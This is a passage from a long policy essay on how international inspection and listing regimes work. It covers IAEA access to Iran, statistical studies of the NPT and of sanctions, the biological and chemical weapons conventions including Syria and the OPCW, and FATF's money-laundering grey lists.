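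Iran has also withdrawn its approval of some inspectors, and in September the Board urged it to reverse this, Rudaw reported. At a Security Council meeting in October, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Iran does not deny its safeguards obligations. It told the agency in November that it would resume full inspections once legal and practical conditions allowed, but that talks could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also worried that inspection data could leak, and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its programme. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued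 military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle remains and that Iran is stonewalling.

Iran reasonably fears that information about surviving material could guide the next attack. But Iran was obstructing the investigation before the bombing, and a state that hides highly enriched uranium gives its enemies a reason to assume the worst. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, which inspectors could never have done, but it also left other governments knowing less about Iran's most dangerous material than they had the week before.

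### What the statistics show

Three cases cannot show whether the regime works, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Most NPT members have never tried to build a bomb, but it is hard to work out how many would have tried without the treaty.

The selection problem in Hoffman's review of treaties arises here too. Some members have no interest in nuclear weapons and lose nothing by joining. Others want them but sign under pressure, or inherit membership from earlier leaders, and then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. Both kinds appear in the data as members without bombs. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains the problem in these terms. It reports that six of thirteen earlier studies associated the treaty with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

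Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, based on measurable features of its situation and preferences, and then matched members with similar non-members. In the matched sample, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

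This is a large difference, but matching works only for characteristics that researchers can observe. Governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so two countries that look alike in the data may have had quite different plans. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be very large to reverse their result. The treaty therefore probably has some effect, though it could be considerably smaller than sixfold. Their estimate also covers everything that comes with membership, including inspections and the risk that other states will punish a breach, so it cannot separate the IAEA's contribution from the effect of United States sanctions.

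*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) examines sanctions against nuclear programmes. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in the data for Miller's later book, sanctions stopped only three of 22 programmes already under way. But that figure counts only governments that went ahead despite the risk of sanctions.

Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and eight of them rely heavily on American trade and protection. Those eight never start because they expect sanctions to hurt. The other two have little to lose, so they start and continue despite sanctions. The observed success rate of sanctions is zero out of two, even though the threat of them prevented eight programmes. Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares this to judging speed limits only by the drivers who get tickets.

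Miller therefore studies which countries start nuclear weapons programmes. In the late 1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions more credible by writing penalties into law. If the threat deters, countries that depend on the United States should have become less likely to start programmes after that. Miller finds this pattern in worldwide data for 1950 to 2000. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but after 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, and both depended little on the United States.

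The comparison deals with the selection problem better than a count of imposed sanctions does, but other things changed at about the same time. Suppliers of nuclear equipment began to coordinate their export rules in the mid-1970s, and many more countries joined the NPT. Miller found a similar pattern after accounting for NPT membership, though Fuhrmann suspects that some of the effect attributed to sanctions may still come from the treaty. Dependence on the United States is also hard to interpret, because a country that hosts American troops has more to lose by angering the United States but also less need for its own bomb.

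### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. One explanation for this slower spread gives most of the credit to powerful states, especially the United States. Bell et al. (2023) list alliances, arms transfers, sanctions and civilian nuclear cooperation among the tools it has used, sometimes in combination. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for bombs. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger both the alliance and loans for power reactors, and South Korea cancelled it. Research that Gartzke and Kroenig summarise also supports the idea that countries under another state's nuclear protection have less incentive to build their own weapons.

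The Soviet Union also helped stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe, another reviewer of Miller's book, argues that if the United States had let its friends build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same, leaving both worse off. The two rivals therefore cooperated to stop every country from building them. Since each could expect the other to retaliate, this part of the regime was closer to a self-enforcing agreement than to law enforcement.

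Supplier controls made it even harder to build a bomb. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Since 1992 its members have generally sold reactors and fuel to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if those countries accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. They made an exception for India in 2008. The controls failed to stop the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Such controls can delay a determined government by years, but they seldom stop it.

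The other explanation is that many states want nuclear weapons because they fear a rival will get them first, and inspections can show that the rival is not trying. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* presents this exchange of information as one of the main arguments for the treaty, and adds that no country has built nuclear weapons while under NPT safeguards. This is the mild case of the two-state game. For example, Argentina and Brazil both ran secretive nuclear programmes until 1991, when they agreed to inspect each other's facilities, with the IAEA checking as well. Both joined the NPT later in the decade. Their newly elected civilian governments wanted better relations anyway, but inspections gave each government evidence to show its own generals.

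Kaplow (2014) found that states' compliance with the nuclear rules depends partly on the regime's record with other states, which offers some statistical support for the idea that each state's restraint depends on that of the rest. But the result could also arise because would-be cheats see from a bad record that nobody gets punished. The benefits the regime offers also have a drawback. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA help with making or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek weapons.

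The first explanation seems stronger for countries such as South Korea and Taiwan, which had started weapons programmes and stopped under American pressure. Reassurance probably matters more for the many more countries that could build a bomb but have never seriously tried. Sanctions also depend on inspections, because governments find it easier to agree on penalties when an international body has established the facts. Penalties lose their value as a bargaining tool if compliance does not end them. Miller made this point in a 2019 commentary for the Center for a New American Security, which describes the failure to offer meaningful relief to countries that disarm as a growing weakness of American sanctions (CNAS, 2019).

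Force is the hardest penalty to combine with inspections. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret programme that inspectors did not discover for ten years. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, argues that studies of nonproliferation should weigh such reactions alongside the chance of success. Iran may now pursue a secret programme too, using material it has already enriched, and other governments have seen that it was attacked the day after it declared a new plant to the IAEA. Supporters of the strikes can reply that Iran reached 60 percent enrichment while inspectors were visiting its plants, and that the inspectors could only report it.

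## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, but the treaties on biological and chemical weapons make no such exception. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of weapons based on germs or toxins. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans weapons based on poisonous chemicals, including their use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of both kinds in war. Both conventions cover science that hospitals, farms and factories also need. Only the CWC created inspectors, so comparing the two may offer some evidence of how much inspectors matter.

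| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Four | About 500 |
| Declarations | Annual, voluntary in practice | Legally required |
| Inspections | None | Routine, and at another member's request |
| Where complaints go | UN Security Council | The treaty's own council and conference, then the UN |
| Penalties of its own | None | Loss of membership rights |
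| Trade with non-members | No specific limits | Bans or conditions for listed chemicals |

### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. His advisers saw little military use for such weapons in a country that had nuclear ones, and they worried that poorer states might learn from American research how to kill large numbers of people cheaply. Britain had already proposed a treaty, and the Soviet Union, which disliked foreign inspectors, eventually agreed to a short text that did not provide for inspections.

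A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. The Council may then order an investigation, and members must cooperate with it, but a permanent member can veto the order. Russia lodged the first such complaint in October 2022, alleging weapons work at Ukrainian laboratories that the United States had supported. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the Council's other ten members abstained. Western governments called the allegation baseless, and Russia's evidence was thin, but the BWC had no inspectors who could have visited the laboratories and settled the matter.

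Since 1987 members have also exchanged yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. The declarations are due by 15 April, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*. Before 2021 no more than half of the members filed one in any year. CBW Events (2025), which follows the talks in Geneva, counted 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about 60 percent of the membership. Another 101 had arrived by August 2025. Nobody at the support unit is assigned to check them. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, also point to doubts about their accuracy and to the number that outsiders cannot read. The Soviet Union filed declarations while hiding the largest biological weapons programme in history.

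### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and was one of the three governments it names as official custodians. Around the time the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union was expanding its own weapons work. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, on paper a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, as cover for this work. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people across several ministries.

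The first public sign of the Soviet biological weapons program came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a nearby military laboratory, but it never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Outside scientists could not settle the question from a distance, and in the 1980s the American biologist Matthew Meselson found the official explanation plausible. He was able to visit the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994, he and his colleagues reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

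Western governments learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 British and American experts toured four Soviet sites. Their hosts obstructed them, but they left convinced that the work was offensive. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths and banned the programme by decree.

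Thirteen years passed between the outbreak and that admission, far longer than the two-state example allowed. Russia agreed in September 1992 to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme, and Russia denies it.

Inspections might have removed one motive for the programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a lie. He changed his mind after touring American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. If many of his colleagues had made the same assumption, Soviet fears resembled the mild case of the two-state game, in which good information is enough. But this is one man's account, and the generals may have wanted the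 weapons regardless of what the Americans were doing.

### Why the verification protocol failed

The Soviet disclosures persuaded many governments that the BWC needed a way to check compliance. Negotiations began in 1995, and in the spring of 2001 their Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. The text would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have made a limited number of visits to sites chosen at random, and could have investigated a site if one member made a serious accusation against another.

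The United States rejected the text in July 2001. Its officials argued that inspectors would seldom recognise weapons work, because the same equipment can make vaccines, and that a clean report could give false comfort. They also feared that inspectors would learn the weak points of American defences against biological attack, or steal commercial secrets. Six weeks later *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects that some lawyers thought came close to breaking the treaty. Keeping these projects secret may have been another reason to oppose inspections.

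European governments replied that nobody expected the protocol to catch every cheat, but that it would have made cheating harder. A cheating state would have had to maintain a false declaration, train its staff to lie to visitors and risk an investigation. I think this is the stronger argument, though it depends on other governments reacting to what the visitors found. The protocol might have failed even without the American refusal, since China, Iran and Pakistan also wanted changes and the negotiators worked by consensus. At the end of the year the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and members suspended their conference for a year.

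### What the chemical inspectors can do

American drug companies distrusted the biological protocol, but American chemical manufacturers had helped to negotiate the CWC and lobbied for it, partly because of its limits on trade with non-members. Members may not trade the more dangerous listed chemicals with non-members, and they must obtain assurances about end use before selling them certain others. The manufacturers' association warned that the industry could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. As with the Montreal Protocol, the trade limits made membership more attractive as more countries joined. Every UN member state except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan now belongs, so the limits affect few countries.

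The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Members must declare any weapons, any plants that made them, and civilian sites that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors watched the destruction of declared weapons, and they visit some of the civilian sites. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, and the OPCW makes around 200 visits a year. That averages about one visit per site every 25 years, although riskier sites get more.

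Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The accused government may shield secrets unrelated to the accusation, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. Yet no government has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the accused could demand an inspection in return.

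The OPCW has some enforcement power in the strict sense. Its conference of all members can suspend a state's rights and privileges, recommend that other members take collective measures such as sanctions, and refer grave cases to the United Nations. Like the IAEA's Board, the conference cannot by itself cut off a country's trade or money.

### Destroying the declared stockpiles

OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) records that members finished destroying all declared chemical weapons in July 2023. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) puts the declared total at 72,304 tonnes. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. The other members asked for progress reports and visits but imposed no penalty. That was sensible,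 because both countries were plainly trying to destroy their stockpiles, and Russia needed foreign money to build some of its destruction plants.

Much of this might have happened without the CWC. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the older American weapons in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to keep no more than 5,000 tonnes each. The CWC later took both to zero. It also brought in countries with smaller arsenals, including India, South Korea and Albania. Without inspectors, each government would have had to trust the others' word that the weapons were gone, and few would have trusted Russia's word after the Soviet biological programme.

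### Syria before and after Assad

Syria joined the CWC under threat of attack. After a nerve agent killed hundreds of people in a Damascus suburb in August 2013, the United States prepared air strikes, and Russia brokered a deal in which Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out of the country in 2014, during the civil war, and other states destroyed them. The inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

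The declaration was incomplete, and the inspectors suspected this almost immediately. They reported gaps and contradictions in it to the Executive Council every month, but Syria would not explain them and went on using chemical weapons. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) mentions a sarin attack in 2017 and a chlorine attack in April 2018, both of which the United States answered with air strikes. American officials concluded that Syria used chlorine again in 2019, so the strikes did not end the chemical attacks, although they may have made the government more careful about sarin. Chlorine is hard to control through declarations because it has many civilian uses and becomes a chemical weapon under the treaty only when someone intends to use it as one.

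For years the OPCW could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to name the culprit. The joint investigation that the Security Council set up with the OPCW in 2015 blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and the Islamic State for others. Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members got round the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its new team reported in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on one village in March 2017, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* notes that Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the government had used such weapons.

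The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes this as the first such sanction against any member. The suspension had no visible effect on President Bashar al-Assad, who had survived a decade of war and much harsher Western sanctions. European governments also froze the assets of Syrian officials and scientists connected with the programme, apparently with as little effect.

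After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors back. Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) cites information pointing to more than 100 others. By May 2026, the inspectors had resolved only seven of 26 open questions about the original declaration. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, which the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called a "momentous discovery", according to UN Geneva (2026).

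In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syria has also declared another production facility, ThePrint reports, and in November the inspectors found what they believe is more production or weapons equipment. The work is still difficult. Inspectors had to leave the country for several weeks in the spring because of threats in the region, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone accounted for them.

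The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision required Syria to first complete every measure the Council had demanded, and in May the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none. But *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that the members had authorised the Council in November 2025 to take account of progress, and that the Council adopted the restoration by consensus, with 67 countries sponsoring it. The OPCW has given up some leverage while much of the work remains. I think that was reasonable, because the new government did not commit the attacks and has its own reasons to expose them. Raed al-Saleh, the minister who deals with the OPCW, used to lead the White Helmets, the rescue workers who treated many of the victims.

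Russia's UN ambassador told the Security Council in September that Russia still had "reasonable doubts" about the OPCW's findings on the Assad government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Syria's ambassador said at the same meeting that Syria was preparing its first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons. The inspectors' records could be useful there, years after they failed to influence the people the inspectors accused.

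### Why the comparison is not a fair test

No government is known to have carried out a large biological attack since the BWC took effect, even though that treaty has no inspectors. Syria, however, used chemical weapons repeatedly after it joined the CWC, which does have them, and Britain accuses Russia, another member, of the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. This difference doesn't show that inspectors encourage attacks. Chemical weapons have had more obvious uses for a government fighting rebels in a city, while a contagious disease could spread back to its own troops.

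Chemical weapons are also easier for outsiders to see than biological ones. Large chemical arsenals filled guarded depots and took many years to destroy in special plants, where inspectors could count what went in. A biological programme does not need a large stockpile, and its laboratories may look like those of a medical institute. Governments probably accepted inspectors for chemical weapons partly because inspection would work better there. The treaty with inspectors thus also had the easier task, which is the same selection problem that Hoffman's team faced with enforcement clauses.

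The OPCW did best at confirming the destruction of weapons that governments had declared. No member of the BWC admits to having biological weapons, so inspectors under that treaty would have no declared stocks to check. Nearly all their work would be looking for what governments wanted to hide, the part of the OPCW's job that went badly in Syria.

Biological inspection can still expose violations. UN inspectors in Iraq used import records and repeated interviews to show that the government was concealing a biological weapons programme, and Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995. But those inspectors, like the IAEA's in Iraq, had unlimited access and the backing of an embargo, and the rejected protocol would have provided neither. Inspections under the protocol might have revealed only as much as the four visits to Soviet sites in 1991, which left the visitors certain that their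 hosts were lying but unable to prove it to others.

### Whether the biological ban set a norm

Defenders of the BWC argue that it helped to make biological weapons shameful, which has restrained governments even without inspections. Richard Guthrie, who writes the daily reports from the Geneva talks, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the weapons did not spread in the way many commentators had feared, and that the BWC had "a major part to play in this success".

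Some of the evidence supports him. No government openly claims a right to have biological weapons, though several openly maintain nuclear ones. The Soviet Union worked hard to hide its programme, and Yeltsin ended it, at least officially, when he wanted better relations with the West. Russia's 2022 complaint about Ukraine would have made no sense unless other countries regarded such weapons as disgraceful. The BWC also requires members to ban the weapons at home, and many have passed criminal laws, so a scientist who helped to make one could go to prison even in countries where international inspectors have never been.

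Other explanations fit most of these facts equally well. Nixon gave up biological weapons before the treaty existed, largely for military reasons. Many other governments may never have wanted them, and those that wanted a weapon of mass destruction often preferred a nuclear or chemical one. The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a government that did want them, and it counts against the norm. It signed the ban and then increased its efforts, perhaps partly because the United States had stopped. South Africa also ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a party to the treaty.

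The norm therefore probably had most influence on governments that were only mildly interested in the weapons. It gave officials and scientists who opposed such work a legal argument, and it made discovery more politically damaging. It did not stop leaders who thought the weapons valuable and expected to keep them secret. Nobody has good data on how many governments fall into each group, because a state that quietly decides against a programme leaves little evidence.

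### The current attempt to strengthen the treaty

Since 2022 a working group has been trying to fill some of the BWC's gaps. Its draft would create a body to advise members on new science and another to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. The science body is modelled partly on the CWC's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). On verification, the draft would set up a further group to continue the discussion, so even full agreement would not produce any inspectors soon.

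By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, in formal or informal meetings. Agreement on the whole text is further off than that suggests, because any member can still block the package and the remaining passages are the hardest. The United States has questioned wording that could make verification legally binding. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to export equipment to them, while exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse. Russia and Iran have raised objections at several recent sessions, and in August the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC.

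The group's chairman, the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer, told delegates in August that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and urged them to close the gap between such advances and the rules. The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December, before it reports to a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference that created the group, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to ask privately whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie, of CBW Events, considers the Geneva Protocol the obvious choice. It bans only the use of biological and chemical weapons, but its remit would cover investigations of suspected attacks and the scientific advice those investigations need.

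## Audits of money-laundering controls and aviation safety

The chemical weapons inspectors had good evidence against Syria, but few people outside governments had a practical reason to act on it. Banks do have a reason to act when the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) criticises a country's controls on money laundering, as do aviation regulators when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) finds that a government supervises its airlines badly. Neither body can fine anyone, but banks may drop customers in a country that FATF has listed, and the United States and the European Union restrict airlines based in countries with weak oversight. Both bodies are models for proposals to certify how well countries regulate AI.

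### Forty recommendations and two sets of scores

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. No treaty gives it authority, and its 40 recommendations are non-binding. It has about 40 members, but regional bodies apply the same standards elsewhere, so the system covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

Under the recommendations, countries should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, confiscate criminal profits and freeze the assets of people under UN sanctions. Banks should verify their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Other recommendations cover the true owners of companies, the supervision of banks and casinos, and cooperation with foreign police.

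Officials from other countries carry out the evaluations. They read the country's laws, spend about two weeks there interviewing police, prosecutors and bankers, and write a report that the members debate and adopt. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) note in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* that the current round began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. In June, FATF adopted its reports on Canada and Türkiye (FATF, 2026).

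The evaluators give each country two sets of scores. They rate its written law as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the 40 recommendations. They rate its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on eleven outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute laundering. A country with an exemplary law on suspicious transactions can score well for its written law and still get a low mark for effectiveness if its banks report little and its police ignore the reports.

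### The grey and black lists

Poor scores lead to a closer review. In the previous round, for example, a country qualified for review if it was partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 20 recommendations, or if it scored low on at least six of the eleven outcomes. It then usually had a year to improve. A country that still falls short after that year but commits to an action plan with deadlines goes on the grey list. A country that makes too little progress or refuses to cooperate can go on the black list. In 2024 FATF decided to leave the least developed countries out of this process unless they pose a significant risk, and to give those it does review two years to improve instead of one.

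FATF last changed its lists on 30 October 2026. The grey list had 22 names after the June meeting, and FATF removed four and added none at the October meeting.

| List | Jurisdictions, October 2026 | What FATF asks others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict financial links, for example by closing North Korean bank branches |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Apply stricter checks to transactions |
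| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the findings into account when judging risk |
| Removed in October | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | Nothing further |

FATF also warned Vietnam that it would consider "next steps" if the country made no tangible progress before the next meeting, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta.

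### Monaco's 28 months on the grey list

Monaco's economy relies heavily on private banking and wealthy foreigners. In January 2023 Moneyval, the anti-money-laundering body for much of Europe, published an evaluation that found serious weaknesses in how Monaco investigated and punished money laundering. The government passed new laws and set up a larger financial security authority that year, but could not yet show enough results.

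FATF put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024. Under the action plan, Monaco mainly had to change its practices by hiring more judges and prosecutors, punishing companies that broke the rules, confiscating more property, and asking foreign governments more often to seize criminal assets. In June 2025 the European Commission added Monaco to the EU's own list of high-risk countries, which obliges European banks to apply stricter checks. FATF does not ask for such checks on grey-listed countries.

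Tanti (2026) reported in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* that Monaco received a preliminary pass in June 2026 but still needed an on-site assessment. A site visit lets FATF confirm that the reforms are working and that the government means to keep them. FATF removed Monaco from the grey list at the end of October, as Brodie (2026) reported in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*.

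Monaco might have passed some of these reforms anyway, since the Council of Europe and the EU were also pressing for them. But the plan had targets with deadlines and a final inspection, and the government kept working on it until Monaco passed the inspection. Monaco's removal from the list shows that it did what the plan required, but nobody has shown how much less money criminals now launder there.

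### Why banks act on the lists

FATF relies on banks because they control access to international payments. A small bank in a poor country usually cannot send dollars abroad by itself. It holds an account, called a correspondent account, with a large bank in New York or London, and the large bank makes the payment.

Suppose a large bank earns $300,000 a year from such an account. After FATF lists the small bank's country, extra checks cost the large bank $100,000 a year. The large bank also thinks its annual risk of a $500 million penalty has risen by a tenth of a percentage point, which adds an expected cost of $500,000 a year. The account now costs more than it earns, so the bank closes it, whether or not it cares about money laundering.

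HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in penalties in 2012, partly because it had put Mexico in its lowest risk category while drug cartels laundered money through its Mexican branch. Regulators also point banks to the lists. After the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks to consider FATF's position when they review their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

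*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) tested whether this pressure changes laws by looking at whether countries had made terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF recommends. After FATF revised its listing process in 2010, listed countries adopted such laws faster than comparable unlisted countries. The effect was larger for countries with more to lose in international markets. Morse argues that investors and banks trust FATF's assessment, so they treat a listing as a sign of risk and restrict credit, which gives the government a reason to change the law.

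Thailand fits this account. FATF moved it to a more serious category in February 2012, new Thai laws on terrorist financing took effect a year later, and FATF removed the country from its lists in June 2013. But FATF also gives listed countries detailed instructions and regular meetings, so some of the effect Morse found may come from that attention and advice.

### What a listing costs

Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. Morse compared lending to 39 countries between 2010 and 2015, ten of them on the grey list, and found that listing reduced bank inflows by around 15 to 16 percent.

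*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a study for the International Monetary Fund by Kida and Paetzold (2021), covers all foreign capital, including direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and loans. Its main difficulty is that countries with weak controls often have other problems that also put off investors. Kida and Paetzold assembled 2,842 variables that might matter, from American interest rates to credit ratings. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables with little predictive value, first to find the ones that predict capital inflows and then to find the ones that predict grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding constant every variable that either search selected.

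Quarterly capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP around the time of listing (95 percent confidence interval: 4.6 to 10.5 percent). A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter. That is a severe drop, though about one in four developing countries in the data had a larger one during the global financial crisis.

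The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. The estimate is 4.8 percent if the study counts one quarter on either side of the announcement and 8.2 percent if it counts four. Only 0.7 percent of the observations involve grey-listing, and they come from 28 countries. The method also cannot correct for unmeasured factors, such as a corruption scandal that alarms both investors and FATF. The drop may be brief, since a separate analysis of the same data shows inflows recovering within a few quarters.

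Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, find a smaller effect, with bank and capital inflows falling by an estimated 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Their estimate is lower partly because they try to isolate the extra effect of the formal listing, and banks may start to withdraw while an evaluation is still under way. They also find that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost flows return after a country is removed from the list, probably because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

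A reanalysis of Morse's lending data, using a fuller record of FATF's listings and newer statistical methods, found no significant link between listing and bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. One explanation is that banks already consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so FATF's verdict on a whole country adds little to what they know. The evidence therefore supports the claim that listing harms some countries, most likely poorer ones that depend on foreign banks, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the average effect.

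Governments may change their laws if they expect large economic harm, even if the actual harm is small. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study by La Trobe University in Australia, notes that businesses and civil society have in some cases used the threat of economic damage to press governments to comply. This would help explain how the lists can change laws while economists disagree about whether they affect flows of money. The threat could weaken if governments came to believe the studies that find no effect.

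### Paper laws, charities and unequal leverage

FATF has had more success getting countries to pass laws against money laundering than getting those laws to work. Its own review in 2022 found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put the 40 recommendations into law, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent of the countries it had assessed scored low or moderate for how well banks and other businesses prevented laundering. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion a year and that the authorities seized well under 1 percent of it.

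FATF's standards require firms that set up companies for clients to verify who those clients are. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this rule by posing as consultants and sending more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none. Firms in tax havens, which FATF and other bodies had pressed for years, followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

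FATF added the effectiveness scores in 2013 to deal with this problem, and Monaco's action plan shows that FATF now asks for more than new laws. But confiscations and prosecutions are only indirect evidence, because nobody can observe the total amount of laundering.

Charities have suffered from both governments and banks. Until 2016, FATF described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Some governments have used its recommendations to justify controlling critics. In December 2020, Türkiye passed a law that it presented as a response to its FATF evaluation. The law let the interior minister suspend association staff who faced terrorism charges, which Turkish prosecutors often bring against activists and journalists. When FATF grey-listed Türkiye in 2021, it told the government not to disrupt legitimate charities.

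Banks also see little profit in a charity that sends money to a war zone. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported problems with banks, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts. FATF's lists do not cause all of these problems, because banks also fear breaking American sanctions law. FATF tells countries not to cut off whole classes of customers and to protect humanitarian payments and remittances, but it cannot force a bank to keep an account open or to close one.

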